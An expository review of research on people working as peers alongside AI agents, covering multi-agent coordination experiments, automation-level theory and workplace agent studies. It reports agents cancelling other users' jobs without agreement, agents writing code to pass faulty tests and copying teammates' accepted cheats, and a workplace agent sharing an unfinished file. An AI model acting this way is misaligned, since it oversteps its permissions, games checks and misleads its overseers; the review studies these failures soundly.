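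*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much groups of agents lose by interfering with one another. In each task, several users share a limited resource. The researchers compared a single agent serving all the users, which they call a coordinator, with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages.

In one task, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the jobs that finished, as a percentage of the best possible result. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30%, compared with 64% for a coordinator that used the same model. Teams that could not exchange messages reached 7%.

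The share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop. Still, multiplying one agent's output by the number of agents may overestimate what a team produces, since a supervisor with sixteen agents might have only four working.

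GPT and Qwen agents did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher. This is awkward for a supervisor, because the group may gain from an intervention that the owner of the cancelled job would never have accepted.

The team seems to have struggled in the budget task because no agent was in charge of priorities. When the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, teams of every size did better. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In a related task, four users' agents competed to merge bug fixes into a repository before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. Telling the agents the order of priority eliminated this difference.

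In a third task, agents filled a shared food order or booking for a group, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference, because the problem was timing. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read the message before ordering. For Opus 5, when the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they just ran them again.

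Agents can also do better without direct messages. In a fourth task, which involved urgent appointments at a clinic, Opus 5 agents handled 81% of patients correctly without them and about 70% with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

No people took part, unlike in experiments on mixed teams, and the researchers designed the tasks so that users' requests would clash. The results do not show how well a human supervisor would have done, but they suggest that the supervisor would have to supply an order of priority in one case and a rule about reading messages in another. Supplying these is different from taking over a stalled agent's work, and a supervisor who checked each agent in turn, as the formula assumes, might never discover that either was missing.

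### Errors that spread

Dependent agents can also copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a form of cheating in which an agent passes an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Across 17 experiments, agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which its instructions forbade, or it could report the fault.

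When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted each piece. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, although the record also gives agents a method they might not have found themselves.

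This makes ordinary supervision less effective than it looks. Even if the engineer reviews every piece of code and rejects a cheat, cheating can spread if other agents can still see it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer did almost exactly this kind of review and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat.

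Spot checks also become harder to interpret when cheating spreads between agents, because the rate in one round is a poor guide to the rate a few rounds later. If agents cheated independently at a rate of 7%, someone supervising sixteen of them could expect about one cheat per round and plan her checks accordingly. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, planting a single cheater was enough to start the spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planting to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

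For the same reason, agreement between agents is weaker evidence. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers matched. That is sensible if the agents work separately, but if they share a repository, one may have copied the other.

Warnings reduced cheating when they came early. When one agent in a team cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates cheated as well. One message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. It would therefore help for a supervisor to post a warning before an automatic check approves the bad work, which requires her to know about the faulty test early.

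The habit did not always last. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. A fresh agent given only the previous agent's written notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution, at least against this kind of cheating.

The choice of model made a larger difference than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. But the ranking of models may not hold in other settings. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A supervisor would have to test the agents together, on work like her own, because a model that behaves well alone can behave differently in a team.

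## What it means to be a peer rather than an operator

The fan-out formula assumes that a person's whole job is keeping agents busy. But the engineer has a payments module to write, and nobody has asked her to monitor the four agents. The features that make her a peer can vary independently, so a finding about operators may apply to her in some respects but not others.

### Authority, initiative, dependence and answerability

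Four questions separate her position from an operator's.

| | Pilot with an autopilot | Developer who approves an agent's commands | Engineer beside four agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds authority? | The pilot, over the whole flight | The developer, over actions that need consent | The engineer over payments, the agents over their own modules |
| Who may start an exchange? | Mostly the pilot, though alarms can interrupt | Mostly the agent, when it needs permission | Anyone, in the shared channel |
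| Who depends on whom? | The autopilot needs settings, and the pilot relies on it to fly accurately | The agent waits for the developer's answer | Payments needs correct prices, and the cart needs working payments |
| Who answers for the result? | The pilot | The developer, at least for what they approved | The engineer for payments, and nobody in particular for how the modules fit together |

Authority here means the power to act on someone's output, contest it or override it. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this definition to classify authority in 86 papers on people who work with AI. Raters often disagreed about who held it. Before they resolved their differences, one pair agreed on only 5 of 15 papers, and another pair agreed on 6 of 10. In the shop, authority depends on the module. The engineer can reject any change to payments, but the second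 coder can change the price format without asking her.

The right to start a conversation is separate from authority. An agent that cannot overrule anyone may still interrupt people many times a day. With Team Agent, the workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied, either the agent or a person could start a private conversation, but a team could restrict the agent to messaging members who had agreed to it. This setting limited whom the agent could interrupt without changing anyone's authority.

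*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows four categories of dependence from the psychology of human teams. In pooled interdependence, members contribute to a result without interacting. In sequential interdependence, one member must act before another can. In reciprocal interdependence, two members go back and forth, and in intensive interdependence, everyone works as a unit. The engineer's code reads the catalogue's prices, so the dependence was sequential. She treated the catalogue as a separate contribution to the same shop, as if the dependence were pooled, and nobody on the team was managing it as sequential.

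If the shop charges 20 cents for a €19.99 order, its manager will probably go to the engineer first, because her module took the payment. She would have to answer for an error she had no authority to prevent. An operator usually has both the responsibility and the authority. A pilot, for example, answers for the flight and can overrule the autopilot. Shi and colleagues argue that accountability requires authority, a traceable record and consequences. The second coder, an agent, had the authority and left a record, but it cannot lose its job or its reputation, so the consequences fall on people.

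### Three hard cases

If the shop gives the engineer a button that stops all four agents, she has the last word, but that alone does not make her their operator, by the reasoning in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The report argues that calling an AI system a teammate does not imply a loss of human control, and that how much control teammates have over one another depends on the task.

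That settles whether she can still be a teammate, but her performance depends on what the shop expects her to do with the button. If she may press it when she happens to notice a problem, as anyone may pull a fire alarm on seeing smoke, she can keep her attention on payments and remains a peer. If she must stop the agents before a bad change reaches customers, she has an operator's duty and needs an operator's knowledge of all their work, on top of a full-time job. The button does not give her that knowledge, so on the morning of the price change she would have had no reason to press it.

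Now suppose the planner posts a task, "add refunds in Swiss francs", and assigns it to her. This gives an agent authority over part of her day. She is still a peer if she can decline or negotiate the task and the agents can do the same with her requests. If she can't, she is a subordinate. Experimenters have rarely studied this arrangement. By Hughes and Habli's count, people managed others in 20 of 54 studies, and an AI did so in two.

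This case also shows that a person can be busy and still be out of the loop. The planner would have gathered the information, analysed it and selected the action, leaving the engineer to carry it out. She might know every line of the refunds code but not why the shop needs francs, or whether another agent has already started on the same feature.

The last case is an approver whom a researcher or a vendor calls a teammate. A rough test of whether the label fits is to consider what would change without the AI. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. They contrast it with one in which doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent, and so also had to coordinate with one another. Without the AI, each endoscopist had the same job and less advice. But if the shop's second coder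 disappeared, nobody would maintain the catalogue, because the engineer depends on it for a part of the work she doesn't do.

### What experiments on "teams" have studied

By this test, many experiments on human-AI teams are about advice. Hughes and Habli reviewed 54 studies from 53 papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in their titles or keywords. People's most common job, in 18 of the studies, was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision.

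The largest group of studies, also 18, fits a type that Hughes and Habli call the "AI assistant," in which one AI contributes and then one person decides. These are a third of the 54 studies, although Qadri and colleagues describe nearly half of this literature as being about assistants. The share rises to 44% if we add six studies in which one person and one AI went back and forth under a single leader. In one of the six, a person and an AI cooked together in the video game *Overcooked*, and the AI followed the person's instructions.

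Very few of the teams looked like the engineer's. Most had one person and one AI, and the rest had either several people with one AI or one person with several AIs. No study had pooled interdependence, in which people and AI systems work separately and their results have to fit together at the end. The closest match in numbers is a pair of studies with the space-combat game *Netrek*, in which one person played alongside five to seven AI players and shared the leadership with them. Hughes and Habli classed the teams in both studies as short-lived, so the studies offer little guidance to someone who has fallen weeks behind on a colleague's work.

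These counts are approximate because one researcher did the coding and often had to judge how long a laboratory team would last if its task were real. The wider problem is that the word "team" is so vague. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded under a strict definition, in which the AI must be more than a tool and must have abilities the people lack. Shi and colleagues found team vocabulary such as "teamwork" or "coordination" in 14 of 27 papers about one person and one AI. Only 20 of the 86 papers they reviewed specified who could see the AI's output. They chose the papers to expose differences like these, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But anyone who wants to apply a finding about "AI teammates" to the engineer has to check what the people in the experiment did.

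### The objection to dividing up the work

Some researchers think that levels of automation are the wrong starting point for teamwork, however finely they divide a job.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers use to decide whether a person or a machine should perform each function. Such lists assume that a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work itself, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?"

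Suppose a human colleague at the next desk used to maintain the shop's catalogue. When the second coder takes over, the engineer still writes payments by hand, so her own function stays at the lowest level of automation, but her job changes. She used to hear about new formats over lunch, and her colleague knew that the payments code read the catalogue's prices because she had once complained about it. Now she has to read a channel to learn about new formats, write down what everyone used to know, and test assumptions she used to settle by talking to her colleague.

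Dekker and Woods argue that dividing up functions leaves most of the coordination unplanned. They report no experiment. Their argument doesn't show that dividing up functions is useless, and the shop still has to decide who maintains the catalogue.

### What a team player has to do

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe what that coordination involves, starting with how people work together. They argue that joint activity rests on a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns. The parties must also be able to predict and direct one another, and must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

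The compact obliges members to repair misunderstandings when they find them, to sometimes set aside their own short-term goals, and to warn the others before dropping out. Breakdowns occur when someone abandons the joint work without a clear signal, as when an agent stalls but keeps printing messages.

Sharing information is not enough to maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. The second coder's note was also on a shared display, but nobody checked whether it had been noticed.

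Calls like that take time, and Klein and colleagues list limiting the time and effort spent on coordination as one of their ten challenges. If each agent asked the engineer to confirm ten changes a day, she would have to answer forty requests, most of them irrelevant to payments. Alarms with fixed thresholds don't solve this, because they tend to go off too early or too late. To do better, the second coder would have needed to know what the engineer was relying on.

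In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation then on the horizon could enter fully into such a compact. Part of the obstacle has since gone, because AI agents can accept a task in plain language, explain a plan and report that they are stuck. It is less clear that they do so dependably. Claude Code's agents leave some finished tasks unmarked, and agents in the group-ordering experiments left messages unread.

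Predictability is also hard to achieve, because a more adaptable agent can be harder to predict. Klein and colleagues observe that skilled human teams learn one another's habits over time, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on explicit procedures. A team of agents that start each task with an empty context window is more like the bureaucracy. A written rule about price formats may therefore help the engineer more than months of working with agents that don't remember her.

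### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues made interdependence the basis of a design method called coactive design. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, it defines automation by its interaction with people, and analyses interdependence to determine what designers should automate. Three properties are central to this approach:

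- **Observability:** others can see what a team member is doing and will do next, in relation to the state of the work.
- **Predictability:** a team member behaves consistently enough for others to plan around them.
- **Directability:** others can redirect a team member when conditions or priorities change.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, treat observability and directability as the two properties that designers must build in from the start. They focus on whether users can see what the system is doing and redirect it. When a person and an agent work as peers, each must be able to see what the other is doing and redirect it.

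In the shop, the engineer could observe the catalogue change because the note was in the channel, but she could not have predicted it because nobody had a rule about formats. She could have asked the second coder to keep prices in cents, but only after learning of the change. The second coder had no easy way to see whom its change would affect, since the engineer's tests used made-up prices and nothing in them showed that payments depended on the catalogue. An analysis of how well the engineer monitored the agents would miss part of the problem, which was how little the agents could find out about her work.

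Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to levels of automation, but he disagrees with Johnson and colleagues that the remedy is to treat computers as partners. He writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He wants people to stay clearly responsible, and he thinks designers will make better use of what computers do well if they stop thinking of them as partners.

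Shneiderman treats human control and automation as two separate axes rather than opposite ends of one line. An airbag combines high automation with low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets a surgeon make finer incisions. He recommends that combination for complex, poorly understood tasks, and warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. One example of excessive automation is a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which Boeing left out of the manual and pilots were not trained to override.

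The control axis, however, does not specify who has control, so a framework for peers needs to record it separately for each person. The shop's manager may be able to reverse any change to the catalogue while the engineer can't. The second coder would then be high on both axes for the manager but high only on automation for the engineer.

### How defenders of levels reply

Much of this argument took place in a 2018 special issue of a human-factors journal. The issue responded to David Kaber, who had helped develop levels of automation but had come to doubt how well they guide design. Kaber later surveyed the responses. Mary Cummings thought levels were useful in design only for classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does a task, but a team that has to adapt needs to know who could do it. John Lee argued that automation is never a single independent element and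 proposed analysing it as part of a network. Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed opening the models to teamwork and trust.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. According to Kaber, the elaborations would cover the places where people's responses change abruptly from one level to the next. Endsley replied that levels remained useful but that designers needed a broader model. Hers includes the level of automation along with other variables, such as the interface and the way people interact with the system.

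Defenders have also added observability to their own model, but they call it transparency. A set of NASA slides accepts the routine-failure trade-off, then proposes that transparency can make failures easier to handle without reducing the benefits of automation. The slides describe this as a possible "free lunch".

Given these replies, the dispute is smaller than it sounds. Neither Wickens nor Endsley claims that a level is enough to predict how a person will perform. Their strongest point is that levels produce predictions an experiment can contradict, as the nuclear studies may have done. Interdependence analysis is better at finding where a team might fail than at predicting how often it will, or how much worse one design is than another. It makes sense for the engineer to use interdependence analysis to work out what she needs to know, and then use the operator research to estimate whether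 she is likely to know it.

### Rebuilding the out-of-the-loop argument

Bainbridge's argument had five premises, and each changes when the person is a peer.

When designers automate a job, they leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation. An engineer who works as a peer of AI agents has a whole job of her own, so she needs to follow the agents' work only because her own depends on it.

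To take over, an operator needs skill, an understanding of the process and a current picture of its state. The peer needs the same if she has to finish the catalogue herself. For her own job, she needs only the few facts about the catalogue that payments relies on, so her task is easier than an operator's, provided she knows which facts those are.

*People acquire and keep these things mainly by doing the work.* Writing payments code builds and maintains the engineer's programming skill, but not her knowledge of the catalogue. The FAA design standard states that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively", and she is passive towards the catalogue even when she is active elsewhere.

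An experiment with simulated targeting comes closer than most to her mixture of activity and passivity. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots always did a tracking task and a monitoring task by hand, while a computer helped with targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. With full automation, it did all the targeting. Pilots tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than with none, so handing over targeting work helped their tracking. But they responded more slowly on the monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation, so having plenty to do by hand did not make up for handing over the decision to fire. The slower responses were on the pilots' own task, though, so they do not measure how much the pilots knew about the targeting.

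Once a machine runs a process, the operator no longer does, and the same is true of a peer for each module that an agent handles. The peer's position can be worse than that of Bainbridge's operators, who had usually run the plant by hand at some point. Someone who joins a team of agents may never have worked on the agents' code, and so would have no earlier knowledge for a briefing to refresh.

Among peers, a person's help may be necessary even when each agent is working well by its own standards, whereas a machine with an operator is most likely to need help when something is wrong. The second coder was working well but needed one fact that the engineer had, and neither of them knew that.

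The argument therefore applies only as a warning about out-of-date knowledge. It also needs to cover problems at the boundary between modules, which she can miss and which skill at taking over would not help her detect.

### Four predictions

The following predictions are inferences from research on operators, supervisors and other automated systems. They are not findings about peers.

The engineer will become less aware of the agents' parts but remain aware of her own. The loss should be greatest in comprehension, as it was in the car navigation experiment. The spare time that seemed to help people understand the moving boxes is less likely to help a peer, because she will probably spend it on her own work. A researcher could test this by interrupting the team at random times and asking her equally hard questions about payments and the catalogue.

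**Her recovery will worsen as agents cover more stages of the work.** The engineer would be better prepared to finish the job if the second coder proposed formats and she chose one than if the second coder also made the choice. This is the least certain of the four predictions because there is little evidence for the trade-off among skilled workers. It also applies only to stages she would otherwise have done, so it would not apply to the catalogue if she had no part in it.

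**She will check the agents' work less as they seem more reliable.** In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley describes a broader version of this, the automation conundrum, in which greater autonomy and reliability lower people's awareness and make them less likely to be able to take over. A peer might stop checking sooner than an operator, because she has no duty to check and has her own deadline to meet. But any mistake that showed up in her own module would remind her to check.

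**If the agents need more attention than she can spare, she will miss requests.** Suppose she can spare 12 minutes an hour, and each agent sends two requests an hour that take two minutes each to answer. Three agents use all 12 minutes. Four need 16, so at least a quarter of their requests go unanswered unless she takes time from payments. In practice she would start missing requests before reaching that limit, because they arrive in bunches and she has to pick them out of thirty other messages. An operator's drone usually waits when its request is missed, but an agent with authority over its own module may guess and carry on, so the consequences can stay hidden.

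### What levels leave out

Even if all four predictions are right, they cover only what attention and levels of automation can explain. The undersea scale includes whether a computer asks or reports, but only about its own decision. It does not describe an agent that asks the engineer to change her code, offers help she did not request, or starts a discussion of the team's goals. Klein and colleagues consider goal negotiation essential when circumstances change, but an agent's level of automation does not determine whether or how often it starts such a discussion.

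Levels of automation also describe what a machine is able or allowed to do, but not what it owes anyone. The second coder was free to change the format, but it may have had an obligation to find out first who used the old one. Any such obligation would be the same at every level that let it act. Qadri and colleagues make a related point about Team Agent, which had many of a colleague's privileges without a colleague's social obligations. People's obligations to agents are just as unsettled. If the engineer ignores a question from the first coder, it is unclear whether she is being rude or negligent, or is reasonably putting other work first.

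Finally, a level of automation describes how one machine performs one function, so it cannot describe a failure between agents, or between an agent and a person, when each is doing its job properly. Checking payments against the catalogue's real prices would have caught the shop's error without changing any agent's level at any stage.

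## How agents and people coordinate in a shared workspace

An operator learns what a machine is doing mainly from its alarms and displays, while an engineer working with AI agents learns what they are doing from their messages, requests, edits to shared files and hand-offs of work between team members. An alarm and a message can convey the same information but place different obligations on the person who receives it.

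| Signal | Who starts it | What it obliges the person to do | What happens if the person ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | The machine, when a reading crosses a limit | Find the cause and act | The fault continues, and usually so does the alarm |
| Mode display | Nobody, because it is always on | Check it before acting | The person may misjudge what the machine will do next |
| Message | An agent or a person | Read it and decide whether it matters | Work goes on, and the sender may not know that nobody read it |
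| Request | An agent or a person | Answer it, refuse it or pass it on | The sender waits, looks elsewhere or guesses |
| Edit | Whoever changes the file | Keep their own work consistent with the change | The change stays, and others build on it |
| Hand-off | Whoever passes on the work | Accept the work or refuse it | Nobody does the work, and each side may think the other has it |

Responding to alarms is part of an operator's job, and each alarm usually has one fixed meaning. The second coder's note about the price format had no fixed meaning, and responding to it was not an assigned duty. An edit without a note is even easier to miss, because nobody is waiting for a reply. If the second coder had asked her to approve the new format and waited for an answer, her silence would at least have held up the change.

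### A drone crew with a software pilot

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports three experiments in which crews of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the speed and height limits for each target. The pilot flies the drone and agrees on a speed and height with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. Much like the engineer, each member has their own job and needs information from the others.

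The crews had to deal with both alarms and messages, and they lost points for time spent in an alarm or warning state. A typed message only lit a button, and its text stayed hidden until the recipient pressed a key. In the first experiment, which used all-human crews, people who communicated by text took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. Crews scored higher when this delay was shorter.

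In the second experiment, the researchers sometimes broke the link between two crew members to see how the crew would cope. The crews mostly failed to notice, because gaps between messages are normal in text chat. The engineer has the same difficulty with a quiet channel, which could mean that the agents have nothing to report or that one has stalled.

In the third experiment, 30 crews each flew five 40-minute missions. In ten crews, the pilot was a program, a model of human cognition from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but could not interpret everything people typed, so the researchers gave its teammates templates for their messages. Another ten crews had a novice human pilot. In the last ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right time.

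In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues report that crews with a software pilot did as well over whole missions as crews with a novice pilot, but photographed each target less efficiently. Crews with an expert pilot did best.

The crews also communicated differently. Researchers call sending information before anyone asks for it "pushing" and requesting it "pulling." Crews with the expert averaged 25.5 unprompted status updates, compared with 19.3 for crews with a novice and 14.9 for crews with the software pilot. Crews with the software pilot also had to repeat requests more often.

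Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews did more pulling than pushing. The crews clearly pushed less, but the evidence on pulling is mixed. In the first mission, they asked about one another's status only about 5.5 times, compared with 14 times in the novice crews and 18 in the expert crews. The other crews asked less often with practice, but these crews did not. The software's poor anticipation is one possible explanation, but the templates may also have discouraged conversation.

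### Measuring what a team knows

Questioning one person at a time, as in the experiments with moving boxes, can miss cases where one team member knows something another needs. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) covers these cases by defining team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event.

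To test this, the researchers introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission, and counted how many each crew overcame. They also measured Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), which is based on who told whom about the roadblock and in what order. A crew would score badly if the navigator knew about the new target but never told the pilot.

Crews with the software pilot had lower CAST scores than all-human crews, and their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about one-seventh those of crews with the expert pilot. However, they were not significantly worse than crews with a novice pilot, so having a human pilot was not enough to solve the problem. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, a related analysis, found that when conditions changed, crews with the software pilot and crews with a novice both adapted their communication less than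 the expert crews did.

People might also communicate less with a teammate because they believe it is software. The second experiment tested this with 20 crews that all had human pilots. In half the crews, the researchers told the other members that the pilot was a computer. An early account, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), reported that these teammates seemed to ignore the pilot and send terse messages.

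The final results did not support that impression. Crews sent about as many messages and performed about as well whichever story they had heard, and those who had heard that the pilot was a computer rated it higher as a teammate. This was a weak test of belief, though, because 90% of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human. The wording of the question may have prompted some of those answers.

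The second coder's note about the price format was an example of pushing, but the agent sent it to a whole channel instead of to the one person whose work depended on it.

### Too much information from Team Agent

Sending more messages doesn't solve the problem either, as users of Team Agent found. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams that had used the workplace agent. They chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews are a good source of examples but can't show how common each problem was. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but a separate group of researchers ran the interviews and the analysis.

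In one case, the agent compared different versions of a team's documents and commented wherever they differed, mistaking normal revisions for errors. The next day, developers found many notifications and stopped their own work to check them, which one user said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". Each comment was in effect a request, because somebody had to find out whether the document was wrong.

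The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice-president was senior to the team but did not fix its bugs, and the agent had treated seniority as involvement in the work.

Another user had an unfinished poster in a shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the user replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show it. The agent then posted a link to the poster. It had permission to read the file, but the user was not ready for anyone to see it. In the drone task, a pilot who volunteered information helped everyone, because the crew shared one goal and had no reason to withhold anything. Office workers often have reasons to withhold information, and they rarely write those reasons down.

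An agent's message can also change people's obligations to one another. When colleagues were having a lively debate in a chat, the agent sometimes offered to arrange a meeting. One user pointed out that this creates a "social obligation", since one colleague then has to turn down a meeting with the other, even though neither wanted to meet.

In other cases, the agent's message made people feel less obliged to help. One user described a "bystander effect" when someone asked for help in a group chat. The agent responded, so colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem, but the agent wasn't helping. The colleagues had in effect handed the job to the agent by accident, and the person who had asked was left without help.

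When the agent made a series of mistaken changes to a shared document, people could not easily separate its changes from everyone else's and reverse them. The document software was designed for people who could explain their own edits and would recognise a mistake.

Some users still found the agent indispensable, and one called it a "lifesaver". In one team, it found a design document that had got lost in the chat after its author posted it a month earlier, and the technical lead then approved the document. Another user said the agent had found a bug in a way no person would have tried. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move their conversation elsewhere.

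The agent's initiative produced both these successes and the unwanted comments, so making it quieter would lose some of the benefits. Users also could not easily adjust the agent's behavior. When one user asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the user could not tell what had changed in its memory.

People adapted in ways that made coordination harder. One user learned not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, so they might have missed even a correct warning. Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, into channels the agent could not see. This protected their privacy but left the agent with less of the context it needed to judge what to share.

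### When an agent should ask

An agent that lacks a fact can often either interrupt someone or look for the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out the best choice when several agents share one person's attention.

In the model, each agent has its own task and lacks one fact it needs to finish. Time is divided into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records for the fact or do work that does not depend on it, but not both. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

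The person is available in each period with a fixed probability, answers at most one question per period, and is always right. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

Suppose the first coder needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. It has finished everything else, has asked the engineer and is waiting for her. While she is unavailable, it should search again only if

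q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the engineer's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that she is available in any period, and c is the cost of a search. On average she takes 1/a periods to become available, so w/a is the expected cost of waiting for her. The term in brackets is what a successful search would save.

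If η and w are both 1 and a is 0.5, a successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. If a search costs 0.1, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 3.3%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and that each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the chance falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. The sixth search is below the threshold, so the coder should search up to five times and then wait.

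Whether the agent should have searched before asking depends on the penalty for interrupting her. With these numbers, it should ask immediately if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one with nothing else to do. Suppose a notification costs 1, the answer has a 50% chance of being in the records, and one search is certain to find it if it is there. The other costs stay the same. With no other work left, the expected total cost is 3.1 for searching first and 3.3 for asking first. With one period of other work left, it is 3.6 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first.

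The difference is small, and it arises because the engineer can answer while the agent works, whereas a search takes time away from that work. Asking first also raises the chance that she has to answer, from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more questions is not necessarily making worse use of her time.

When several agents send questions to one person, the best order for her to answer them depends on the whole queue, so no priority score based on each question alone can always give the right order. For example, she may have one urgent question whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two, she may do best to answer the urgent one first. If a third arrives that only she can answer, it may be better to start with the less urgent one, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find its answer in the meantime,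 leaving her free for the third.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. Suppose two agents each need only an answer from the same engineer to finish, neither can find its answer alone, and the penalties for delaying them are 4 and 1 per period. The engineer should first answer the question with the higher penalty. If she is available half the time, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total penalty.

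In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible plan and 18% less than always asking. The researchers also tested it with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers and could question a scripted "person". When the person was available a quarter of the time and search costs were low, the policy cost 27% less than always asking. When the person was always available and search costs were high, the two cost the same, because the best plan was to ask every question.

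The model covers only agents that know what information they are missing and never act on a guess, so it does not cover the second coder, which did not realize it needed to ask about the price format.

### Working on the same design at the same time

People and agents can also coordinate through the changes they make to a shared file. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this with professional designers using Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps.

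In the first of two studies, ten designers could watch an agent build a page step by step and edit the page while the agent worked. Seeing each step helped them predict what the agent would do next and spot misunderstandings early. But it could not tell its own changes from theirs, and sometimes misread or undid their edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working.

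The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, that tracked who had changed what and updated its plan when a designer's edit required it. Twelve designers used Cleo for two tasks and later explained their actions while watching recordings. The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request.

| What the designer did | Share of turns | When designers tended to do it |
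| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched | 70% | They did not know what the agent could do, or had time to spare |
| Left the agent to work | 69% | Their own work was much more important |
| Worked alongside it | 34% | They had no other work, and showing was easier than explaining |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% | They had work of their own, and explaining was easier |
| Stopped it | 7% | They thought it could not do the task, or did not know how to help |

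The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these in one turn. For example, someone might leave the agent to work, finish a job of their own, and then return to watch.

Designers working alongside the agent copied unfinished parts of its work into their own designs, completed steps it had not reached, or changed one element to show how they wanted the rest to look. Some found it easier to adjust the spacing between two elements than to describe the adjustment.

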